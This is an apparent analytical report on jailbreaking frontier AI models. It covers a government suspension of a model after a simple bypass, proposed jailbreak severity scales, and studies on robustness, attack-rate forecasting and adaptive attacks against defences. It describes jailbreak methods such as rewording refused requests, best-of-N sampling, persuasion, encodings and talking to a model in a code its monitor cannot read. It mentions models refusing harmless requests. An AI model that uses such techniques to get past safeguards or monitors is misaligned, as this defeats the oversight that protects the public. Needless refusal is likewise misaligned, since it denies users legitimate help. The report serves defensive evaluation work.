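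She thought the government had overreacted. She argued that any useful model must help defenders find and repair flaws, so Fable was working as intended. Fortune (2026) reports her view that the technique was easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Techzine reports that she denied any jailbreak had occurred. Her denial goes too far if "jailbreak" means getting round a safeguard, because Fable refused one request and then gave much the same help when the researchers reworded it. Her objection is more convincing as a complaint that the safeguard should never have blocked the first request.

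More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to The Decoder, they argued that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that defenders need the best tools available and that the controls were damaging American and global security.

These arguments conflict, because defenders lost little when Fable and Mythos became unavailable if other models are nearly as good. If the two models are much better, defenders lost a lot, but a jailbreak that reached their full abilities would also help attackers a lot. Anthropic reconciled the two claims by saying that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model, whereas Fable offered attackers nothing unique because of its safeguards. So Fable was safe only as long as those safeguards held,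 which is why officials could take even a small bypass seriously.

A demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass would be unreasonable. Resilient Cyber cites a proof, published the same month by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. This counts against treating every bypass as grounds for withdrawing a model. Anthropic warned that such a standard would halt new releases by every leading developer. The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker needs to find a prompt that works, and a safeguard that takes years to defeat may be good enough.

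### A costly jailbreak with little uplift

The suspension is an extreme example for anyone who sees jailbreaks as a reputational problem. Three everyday words were enough to get information that several other models would also provide, and no victim has come forward. Yet Anthropic lost its newest product for almost three weeks, and customers lost a tool they were using for legitimate work. The harm came from the reaction to the jailbreak rather than from anyone's use of it. Anthropic then worked to block a technique it considered close to harmless, which made things worse for honest programmers. A developer that fears another suspension may first fix the bypasses most likely to alarm officials, even if other weaknesses would help criminals more.

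The preparation side can answer that officials reacted to what Fable might do if somebody found a better jailbreak. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code, but the government did not restrict it. Nor did DPD's chatbot face export controls. The words "fix this code" would not have worried officials without a dangerous model behind the safeguards. The reputational damage was therefore this large partly because of the model's capability, and developers should expect more such damage as models improve.

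How worried officials should have been depends on how much a minor jailbreak reveals about the chance of a serious one. Suppose they began with a 10% chance that attackers could find a serious jailbreak of Fable, and that a model with such a weakness has a 95% chance of yielding a minor jailbreak too. If even a well-protected model has an 80% chance of yielding a minor one, the discovery raises the 10% only slightly:

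*(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 12%.*

If a well-protected model has only a 10% chance of yielding a minor jailbreak, the same discovery raises the figure to about 51%.

The first calculation seems closer to the truth. Anthropic had predicted at launch that there would be minor jailbreaks, and had said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to them. A wide safety margin makes them even more likely. The Amazon finding was therefore weak evidence that Fable's safeguards would fail badly, and a short investigation before any shutdown would have been more proportionate. Officials had some reason for haste, though, if they believed that Amazon's technique already gave access to the dangerous abilities. They and Anthropic disagreed about whether it did, and tests could have settled the question.

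The suspension led to some useful preparation. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws. These measures would help with a serious jailbreak as much as with a minor one. An Axios source concluded instead that the government had created a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would no longer defy the White House.

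### Anthropic's severity scale

In software security, companies and governments can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no equivalent in June. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July.

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

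- Capability gain, or uplift, gets the top score only for expert-level output or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack.
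- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public one gets full marks.

A jailbroken model adds less to an attacker's capabilities when its output is unreliable. If it lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the skill to identify those two.

The total sets a minimum rating, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another one. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0, which separates embarrassing jailbreaks from dangerous ones. For example, a famous trick that makes a chatbot write something any search engine would provide is always rated CJS-0.

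One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a component that huge numbers of programs used to record events. An attacker could take control of a computer by getting Log4j to record a certain line of text. A jailbreak that found only this flaw in December 2021 would have scored high for capability gain but zero for breadth, which lowers the total. But the draft lets assessors raise the rating when a single output is bad enough, and it gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as an example. If a jailbreak produced the same answer today, assessors would stop at capability gain and record CJS-0, because the flaw is now public.

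The scale rates Amazon's jailbreak very differently depending on who is right about it. If weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic says, the gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0. If the jailbreak gave access to a cyberweapon, as Sacks says, the gain is large, and some of the other scores are high too. The technique is now famous, although its manual steps lower the score for ease of weaponisation. With a shared scale, officials and Anthropic could have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed someone they both trusted to measure the gain.

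### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, which followed in November 2026, also covers only cyber jailbreaks. Assessors score four components from 0 to 3, and Tom's Hardware describes the ends of each range as follows.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable as the model would be without safeguards |
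| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works in at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the last two likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most and sets both an upper and a lower limit on the final rating. A zero means that the developer's ordinary policies are enough to deal with the jailbreak, not that the developer should ignore it. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised people not to rely on the framework before then.

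Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though it could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The two define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic's definition is based on how much the output would help an expert and how bad the consequences could be, while the Forum's is based on how much of the model's unrestricted ability the jailbreak recovers. For a model like Mythos, both should give similar scores. A complete bypass of an old, weak model recovers all its abilities but may offer nothing that free tools lack, so it seems to fit the Forum's descriptions of both a 3 and a 0. Presumably the comparison with existing tools comes first, since the Forum is interested only in jailbreaks that improve on them.

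Resilient Cyber considers Anthropic's four criteria a solid start but warns that similar scores have already proved limited in software security. CVSS rates a software flaw without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected machine does, and the US government has stopped using it to set deadlines for repairs. The same jailbreak matters much more in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot, but the criteria don't consider how the model is used. Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer an independent body to run the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that is already developing its own scoring system for AI flaws.

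A moving baseline can also understate the danger when several companies release dangerous models at about the same time. Suppose two companies each have a model that can break into hospitals' computer systems, and outsiders can easily jailbreak both. Each jailbreak adds almost no capability beyond what the other company's model provides, so both could receive the lowest rating while hospitals face a serious new threat. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons avoids this problem by using the tools of 2023 as a fixed baseline. A fixed baseline would be less useful for deciding which of a hundred jailbreaks to fix first, because Log4Shell would still be rated severe long after every scanner could find it.

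## Whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak

In October 2024 Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, thought it was far from obvious whether the first models able to cause serious, large-scale harm would still be vulnerable to fairly simple jailbreaks. Adversarial examples remained unsolved after a decade of work, but other problems had gone unsolved for as long before developers solved them with more computing power and data. If robustness improves in the same way, there is much less reason to work on it early, because developers will make models more robust simply by making them better.

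### How capability could help or hurt

A more capable model should be better at working out what a user wants. It might notice, for example, that the chemistry lesson in a short story is a usable recipe. If it reasons before it answers, it can also check the request against its developer's rules.

Some jailbreaks work only on capable models. A model that can't read base64 can't answer a dangerous question written in it. Gleave suspected that jailbreaks resembling social engineering, such as asking the model to adopt a persona, might work better on more capable models, because these models pick up more misleading patterns from their training data. Attackers also gain more from jailbreaking a capable model, and they can use an unprotected one to write jailbreaks for other models.

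More capable models may lose less accuracy when jailbroken, too, although Nikolić and colleagues saw no such trend. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's technical report on its ranking, cites newer research by Zhu and colleagues in which the loss disappears as models become more capable. If that is right, attackers can expect a jailbroken frontier model to perform almost as well as an unrestricted one.

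### Larger models and longer reasoning

Gleave was presenting early results from a study of model size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 8 million to 12 billion parameters to sort text, for instance into spam and ordinary email. An attack succeeded if adding a string of characters turned a correct label into a wrong one.

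Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, an attack that fooled the smallest model almost every time fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, one model was easier to fool than a model with one-fiftieth as many parameters. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but used more computing power. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the message to slightly earlier. When the attacker moved it to the beginning, the training failed at every model size.

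Howe and colleagues then found that when a developer doubled the computing power it used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate by using less than twice as much as before. For example, if the computing power needed for an attack grew with the square root of the amount used for training, the developer would have to quadruple its own to double the attacker's. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers thought it might eventually reverse, but it had not done so at any size they tested.

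Most of these models were classifiers, and all were small by current standards. In the one test on chat models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones were consistently more robust. Those models had already received safety training, so the researchers suspected that the larger ones had learned more from it.

Developers have since also begun using computing power to let models reason at length before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how much two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. The models received no training against the attacks.

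In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it answer 42. For attacks of a given length, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some versions of the test, that rate rose first, because a model with very little time to reason couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either.

More reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. An automated attacker could rewrite each request up to 25 times, and it usually succeeded within a few tries however long the model reasoned. Often it just removed the harmful purpose, as when it turned a question about concealing plans for self-harm into a request for an educational comparison of privacy tools. Zaremba and colleagues argue that answering such a request may not have broken OpenAI's rules. Narayanan and Kapoor had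 made a similar point about phishing emails. A model can apply its rules correctly and still help someone misuse it if the permitted answer is useful enough.

Forty human testers found o1-preview harder to jailbreak when it reasoned for longer. They attacked it at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between were almost the same (16.8, 15.6 and 15.9). Doubling the number of attempts is a real improvement, but a determined person may need only an afternoon to make 23. Attackers can also try to make the model reason less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, but developers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

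*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for these mixed results, based on models that also process images. It hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. Models that are already fairly robust should therefore gain the most from reasoning, and a developer can increase the gain by training the model on attacks first. If so, longer reasoning makes safety training more effective but is a poor substitute for it.

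### When attackers improve as well

The strongest evidence that capability protects a model comes from an experiment that varied both the attacker and the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models to attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. They first retrained the attackers so that they would not refuse to help. Each attacker then tried to get forbidden answers to 50 requests, using PAIR and three other methods that imitate human tactics, with up to 25 attempts at each request.

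The researchers measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Better models were better attackers, and the success rate fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Scores and success rates can't go above 100%, so the researchers put both on a scale that stretches out the ends:

*logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))*

They define the capability gap as *logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)*. Their typical trend across target models is

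*logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.*

They assume that a human attacker would score 89.8% on the exam. Putting that score into the formula gives these predictions:

| Target's exam score | Predicted success rate for a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

If the trend continues, people working alone will find it much harder to jailbreak future models. But attackers can use better tools. If a target scores 80% and an automated attacker scores 60%, the formula predicts a success rate of about 8%. If attackers then switch to a newly released open-weight model that scores 80%, the predicted rate against the same target rises to 31%. When attackers and targets improve at the same pace on this scale, the predicted rate stays the same.

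The attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion is an important part of jailbreaking, though a correlation with exam scores is only indirect evidence.

Four early Llama models from Meta were much more robust than the trend predicted from their exam scores. Three belonged to the Llama 2 family, which was known for refusing even some harmless requests, and the fourth appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models were more capable but lost this extra robustness. So heavy safety training can protect a fairly weak model, but a developer can lose that protection in the next release.

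Safety training may also explain part of the overall trend. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers have often done more work on refusals. The researchers could not separate the effect of capability from that of safety training because companies rarely publish how much they spend on safety training. The experiment also did not include a human attacker. People can reuse a trick they discover on one request for the next, so the table may understate their chances.

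### Similar capability, very different robustness

A public contest in March and April 2025 found a much weaker link between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a shopping assistant that must not sell a gun to a 14-year-old. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

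The organisers compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks that had worked on other models also worked on it. More capable models were somewhat more robust, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason made it slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's tests, Davies (2025) gave an R² of 0.097 for this relationship, so capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies credited most of the recent progress to developers' effort.

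The contest mixed jailbreaks with prompt injections. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while instructions hidden in outside data such as web pages succeeded in 27.1%. Models may also differ less in GPQA scores than in the skills that matter for spotting an attack, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is. All 22 models are also old by 2026 standards.

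FAR.AI's leaderboard compares newer models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues attacked the flagship models of four companies with the same jailbreaks. They built these from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, such as false claims of authority, encodings and invented examples of an assistant complying. They used 1,000 random combinations of techniques and another 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer.

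The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Each attack was first tested on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, it was tested on 24 new ones from that domain, and if it again worked on at least half, it was tested on the domain's full set of 72. An attack that succeeded on 75% of the full set counted as universal.

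| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Jailbreaking the two strongest models costs more than 200 times as much as jailbreaking Grok 4.5. All four models were their developers' leading models, so a difference in general capability is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for hacking alone at $24.

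These tests measured complete products, so the totals don't show whether Fable 5 resisted an attack because the model refused or because a classifier stopped the answer. The results can be used to judge how much protection the public has, but not whether the underlying model has become any harder to fool.

### What it means to find no universal jailbreak

Finding nothing in 1,000 random attacks doesn't mean there was nothing to find. If a share *p* of the possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of drawing none in 1,000 independent attempts would be

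*(1 − p)^1000.*

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the result is good evidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of these combinations work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 67 techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the test could easily have missed many working jailbreaks.

The 500 expert attacks make that less likely, since 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But the expert attacks don't lower the statistical limit, because the expert didn't choose them at random.

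FAR.AI's automated judges were also strict, missing 23.6% of real successes in a check against human judgement. If they missed that share evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on only about 69% and wouldn't count as universal.

The limit of 0.3% applies only to this set of attacks, and Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. They warn that such attacks require more resources but can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

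### Newer models that were easier to break

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later on Fable 5.1. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an open-weight model without refusals to attack each model on 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from insults to ransomware. He counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

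All three models faced two kinds of attack. In a tree search, the attacker writes several versions of a prompt and develops only the most promising ones further. In a persuasion attack, the attacker gets one attempt at rewriting the request, for example as a question from a researcher.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
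| Both together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Fable 5 was about twice as robust as Opus 4.8, but Fable 5's successor was less robust than either. A newer model can therefore be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces.

Part of the difference comes from how often the models replied. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among answered prompts, tree search succeeded at similar rates on all three models (10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%), though refusing more often still protects the public. The persuasion results hardly changed when unanswered prompts were excluded, so Fable 5.1 does seem to have been easier to persuade.

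Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a newer attacking model than he used for Fable 5, which seriously weakens the comparison. Experiments by Panfilov and colleagues suggest that a better attacker could have raised the success rate even if the two Fable models were equally robust. Franco hasn't repeated the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker, and he considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also reverses if only two of the five judges have to agree.

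Robustness also varied by subject. On cybersecurity requests, the two attacks together succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic had made Fable unusually strict about hacking. On economic and other crime, the attacks succeeded 13.5% of the time against Fable 5.1. A general gain in intelligence is unlikely to explain why a model became much more robust on one subject and less robust on another.

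These results are compatible with FAR.AI's, which included no universal jailbreak of Opus 4.8 either, because the two studies tested different kinds of attack. Franco's attacker could write a new prompt for each request, whereas FAR.AI looked for one technique that would get a model to answer most requests in a domain. Their results agree on fixed tricks. When Franco disguised requests with encodings and standard role-play, at most 0.2% of nearly 47,000 attempts worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.

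xAI's Grok has also become less robust. Using random search, FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on the older Grok 4.3. On a leaderboard run by F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, Grok 4.5 scored 45.2 for security, down from 70.3 for Grok 4.3, even though it had the highest capability score of any xAI model there. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 97.4 for security, almost the same as the far more capable Fable 5 at 98.0.

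### How much is capability and how much is effort

On this evidence, developers' effort explains much more of the difference between current models than capability does. The strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's test, for example, took a year or more of work. The results for Grok 4.5 are especially useful because they come from a single model, so capability doesn't vary. FAR.AI's expert attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biology but hundreds for other domains. The automated judges missed more successes in biology than elsewhere, so the true number for biology may not be zero. Even so, targeted safeguards are a more natural explanation for the gap than capability.

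None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment. Companies differ in many ways besides effort, and nobody has trained the same frontier-scale model twice, once with heavy safety work and once without. Effort and capability also can't be cleanly separated, because the same amount of safety work may achieve more on a better model. Larger models learn more from each example of an attack, and a model that reasons well can apply a clear rule to a case it hasn't seen before.

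So far, the answer to Gleave's question depends on the developer. In July 2026, someone with FAR.AI's software and less than $300 could still find a universal jailbreak for two of the four flagship models by combining mostly public techniques. The other two resisted those techniques, though adaptive attacks got some harmful answers out of Fable 5.

Even if greater capability makes a model harder to jailbreak, the gain may not offset the extra harm the model could enable. Suppose the chance of getting past the next model's safeguards is 10%, down from 20%, but the model gives someone misusing it ten times the uplift. If nothing else changes, expected harm rises fivefold. To keep expected harm level, the developer would have to cut the chance further, from 10% to 2%, mostly through work on the safeguards.

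## Whether attack success rates can be projected onto future safeguards

An attack success rate depends on the safeguard and on what the attackers asked for, how skilled they were, how often they could try and who judged the answers. If three successive models had rates of 40%, 20% and 10%, a developer couldn't assume that the fourth would have a rate of about 5%, because those other conditions might also change.

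### What an attack success rate depends on

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that the success rate of the same attack on the same model can depend heavily on which safeguards are running. The company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, close to the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With OpenAI's initial safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and after further fixes it never succeeded.

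Researchers often test models without all the safeguards in the public product. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak test on the model without its production classifiers. For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) turned off an optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models because a misuser would do the same. Both choices are reasonable, but neither test measures how well the complete product resists jailbreaks.

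The choice of requests can matter just as much. Davies, of AISI, said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. If an attack succeeded on 2% of biology requests and 60% of all others, its overall success rate would be 7.8% on a test set that was 90% biology and 54.2% on one that was 10% biology.

Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. Hughes and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 159 harmful questions once each, in plain words, and it gave harmful answers to 0.6% of them. With 100 randomly altered versions of each question, the rate rose to 41%, and with 10,000 it reached 78%.

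Finally, attack success rates depend on what counts as a success. Hughes and colleagues counted any answer with relevant information, even if it was incomplete, whereas StrongREJECT gives more credit to specific and convincing answers. Automated judges are also AI models that attackers can fool, so a program that searches for prompts with high scores may find ones that trick the judge without getting past the safeguard.

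A trend in attack success rates can be projected onto future safeguards only if the requests, the attackers, their budget and the judge stay the same or change predictably.

### How the test changes from one model to the next

OpenAI warns that its policies, judges and test sets all change, and that readers should generally not compare scores from different system cards. It replaced its standard tests of forbidden content with harder ones because its models had come close to the maximum score. It built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the models' error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use. For GPT-5.6, it also merged two categories of request.

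New abilities change which requests matter. Testers might ask a chatbot for a piece of malicious code, but with an agent they have to check whether the jailbreak still works after hundreds of actions. The second test may be harder for the attacker even if the safeguard is no better.

Safeguards tend to improve in jumps. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer while another system checks it. OpenAI used them on the two larger models, Sol and Terra, but not on the small one, Luna. It says Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. Extrapolating from earlier models' results could not have predicted when OpenAI would add these classifiers or how well they would work.

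A new model can also weaken an old safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the example of a capable model monitored by a weaker one. If the capable model understands a language or encoding that the monitor doesn't, the user can hold a conversation with it that the monitor can't follow.

Attackers also improve. Davies said that every time defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An unchanged safeguard might have looked stronger in a test before then than in one a month later.

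### More attempts on the same safeguard

Projection has a much better basis when the safeguard stays fixed and only the number of attempts grows. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, it fails with probability *1 − q*. Two independent attempts both fail with probability *(1 − q)²*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability *(1 − q)ⁿ*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.*

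If *q*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and over 99.9% after 10,000. A safeguard can therefore look excellent in a small test and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

The formula overstates the attacker's chances when the attempts are too similar, because sending the same prompt again may produce the same refusal. When Hughes and colleagues removed the randomness from the models' answers and repeated each unaltered question 500 times, they gained very little. To check for this problem, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to a request by the number of attempts. A result close to 0 means that the attacker mostly repeated one attempt.

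The formula also fails when some requests are much harder than others. Suppose *q* is 0.2% for half of the requests and zero for the rest, so that it averages 0.1%. After 10,000 attempts at each request, the attacker will have succeeded on almost exactly half of them, but the formula predicts success on nearly all of them if the average *q* is used.

And a real developer may react. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and can suspend them. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure a 1% chance of getting the account banned, the chance of succeeding before a ban is only about 9%:

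*0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.*

An attacker who can open ten accounts has about a 61% chance of succeeding, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open another account.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. If an automated judge wrongly calls 0.1% of harmless answers harmful, 1,000 attempts at a request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Hughes and colleagues therefore manually checked every answer their judge flagged.

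### The power law of best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, the attacker makes random changes to a request, such as odd capital letters or scrambled spelling, and keeps trying until one version works or *N* attempts have failed. Hughes and colleagues tried this on the leading models of 2024, and found that the success rate (ASR) roughly followed

*−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b).*

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left side is 0.89 at 100 attempts, where the success rate is 41%, and 0.25 at 10,000 attempts, where it is 78%. If a power law passes exactly through both points, *b* is about 0.28, and each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the left side by about 0.53. The predicted success rate is then about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000, so it keeps rising, but each gain takes ten times as many attempts as the one before.

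We would expect this slow rise if requests vary in difficulty. Easy requests succeed within a few attempts, and the attacker uses the remaining attempts on the hard ones. For example, if the chance of success per attempt were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across requests, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded after *n* attempts would average *1 ÷ (n + 1)*, which is a power law for large *n*. When more of the requests are very hard, this share falls more slowly.

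To test whether the law could forecast success rates, the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the rate at 10,000. For text, the average error was 4.4 percentage points. Predictions for 7,200 attempts were off by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio. However, the method consistently underestimated the success rate on the models that turned out to be easiest to break, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

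Researchers have since disagreed about the exact curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the success rate does not follow a clean power law. Halder and colleagues had found that the power law gives way to exponential growth at large numbers of attempts, but *Escaping Alignment* suggests that this may come from the limited size of the test sets. Once attackers have made enough attempts to break the hardest request in a set of 159, no harder ones remain to slow them down, whereas a larger set would probably contain some. A forecast for ten times as many attempts can still hold despite this disagreement, but one for a million times as many could be badly wrong.

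### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

A developer may test a few thousand requests before a release, while the public sends billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the failures that appear only at the larger scale.

They started from the fact that a refused request may still have a small chance of producing the harmful behaviour. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Measuring a chance of one in a million by sampling would take a very large number of answers, so for most of the experiments they chose one particular harmful answer and calculated how likely the model was to write it, using the probabilities the model assigns to each word fragment.

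If *n* different requests have elicitation probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, the chance that at least one produces a harmful answer is

*1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).*

This formula applies to repeated attempts whose probabilities differ. Most of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, so the researchers needed to know how high the highest probability would be in a much larger set of requests.

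They found that the worst request tends to get worse in a regular way as the number of requests grows. Each tenfold increase shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability toward zero by roughly the same proportion, which is a third in the invented example below.

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one works |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
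| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst case in a large set of requests by fitting a line to the ten highest values in a smaller test set and extending it. They used requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 requests for each. When they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the results, was too low 72% of the time.

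A tenfold error is large for most purposes, but it may be acceptable when the alternative is to assume there will be no failures because testing found none. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that requests after release will resemble those in the test. This might be true of ordinary users for a while, but it is not true of an attacker who reads each refusal and changes tactics. Jones and colleagues did not test their method on such attackers.

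### Defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. In the study, as Willison reported, the success rate against one defence, Circuit Breaker, rose from 8% to 100%.

Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences with three programs and a contest involving more than 500 people. One program learned by trial and error to write better attacks, another kept the most promising prompts and had a language model vary them, and the third used the models' gradients. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

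| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds instructions tuned to stop known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
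| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

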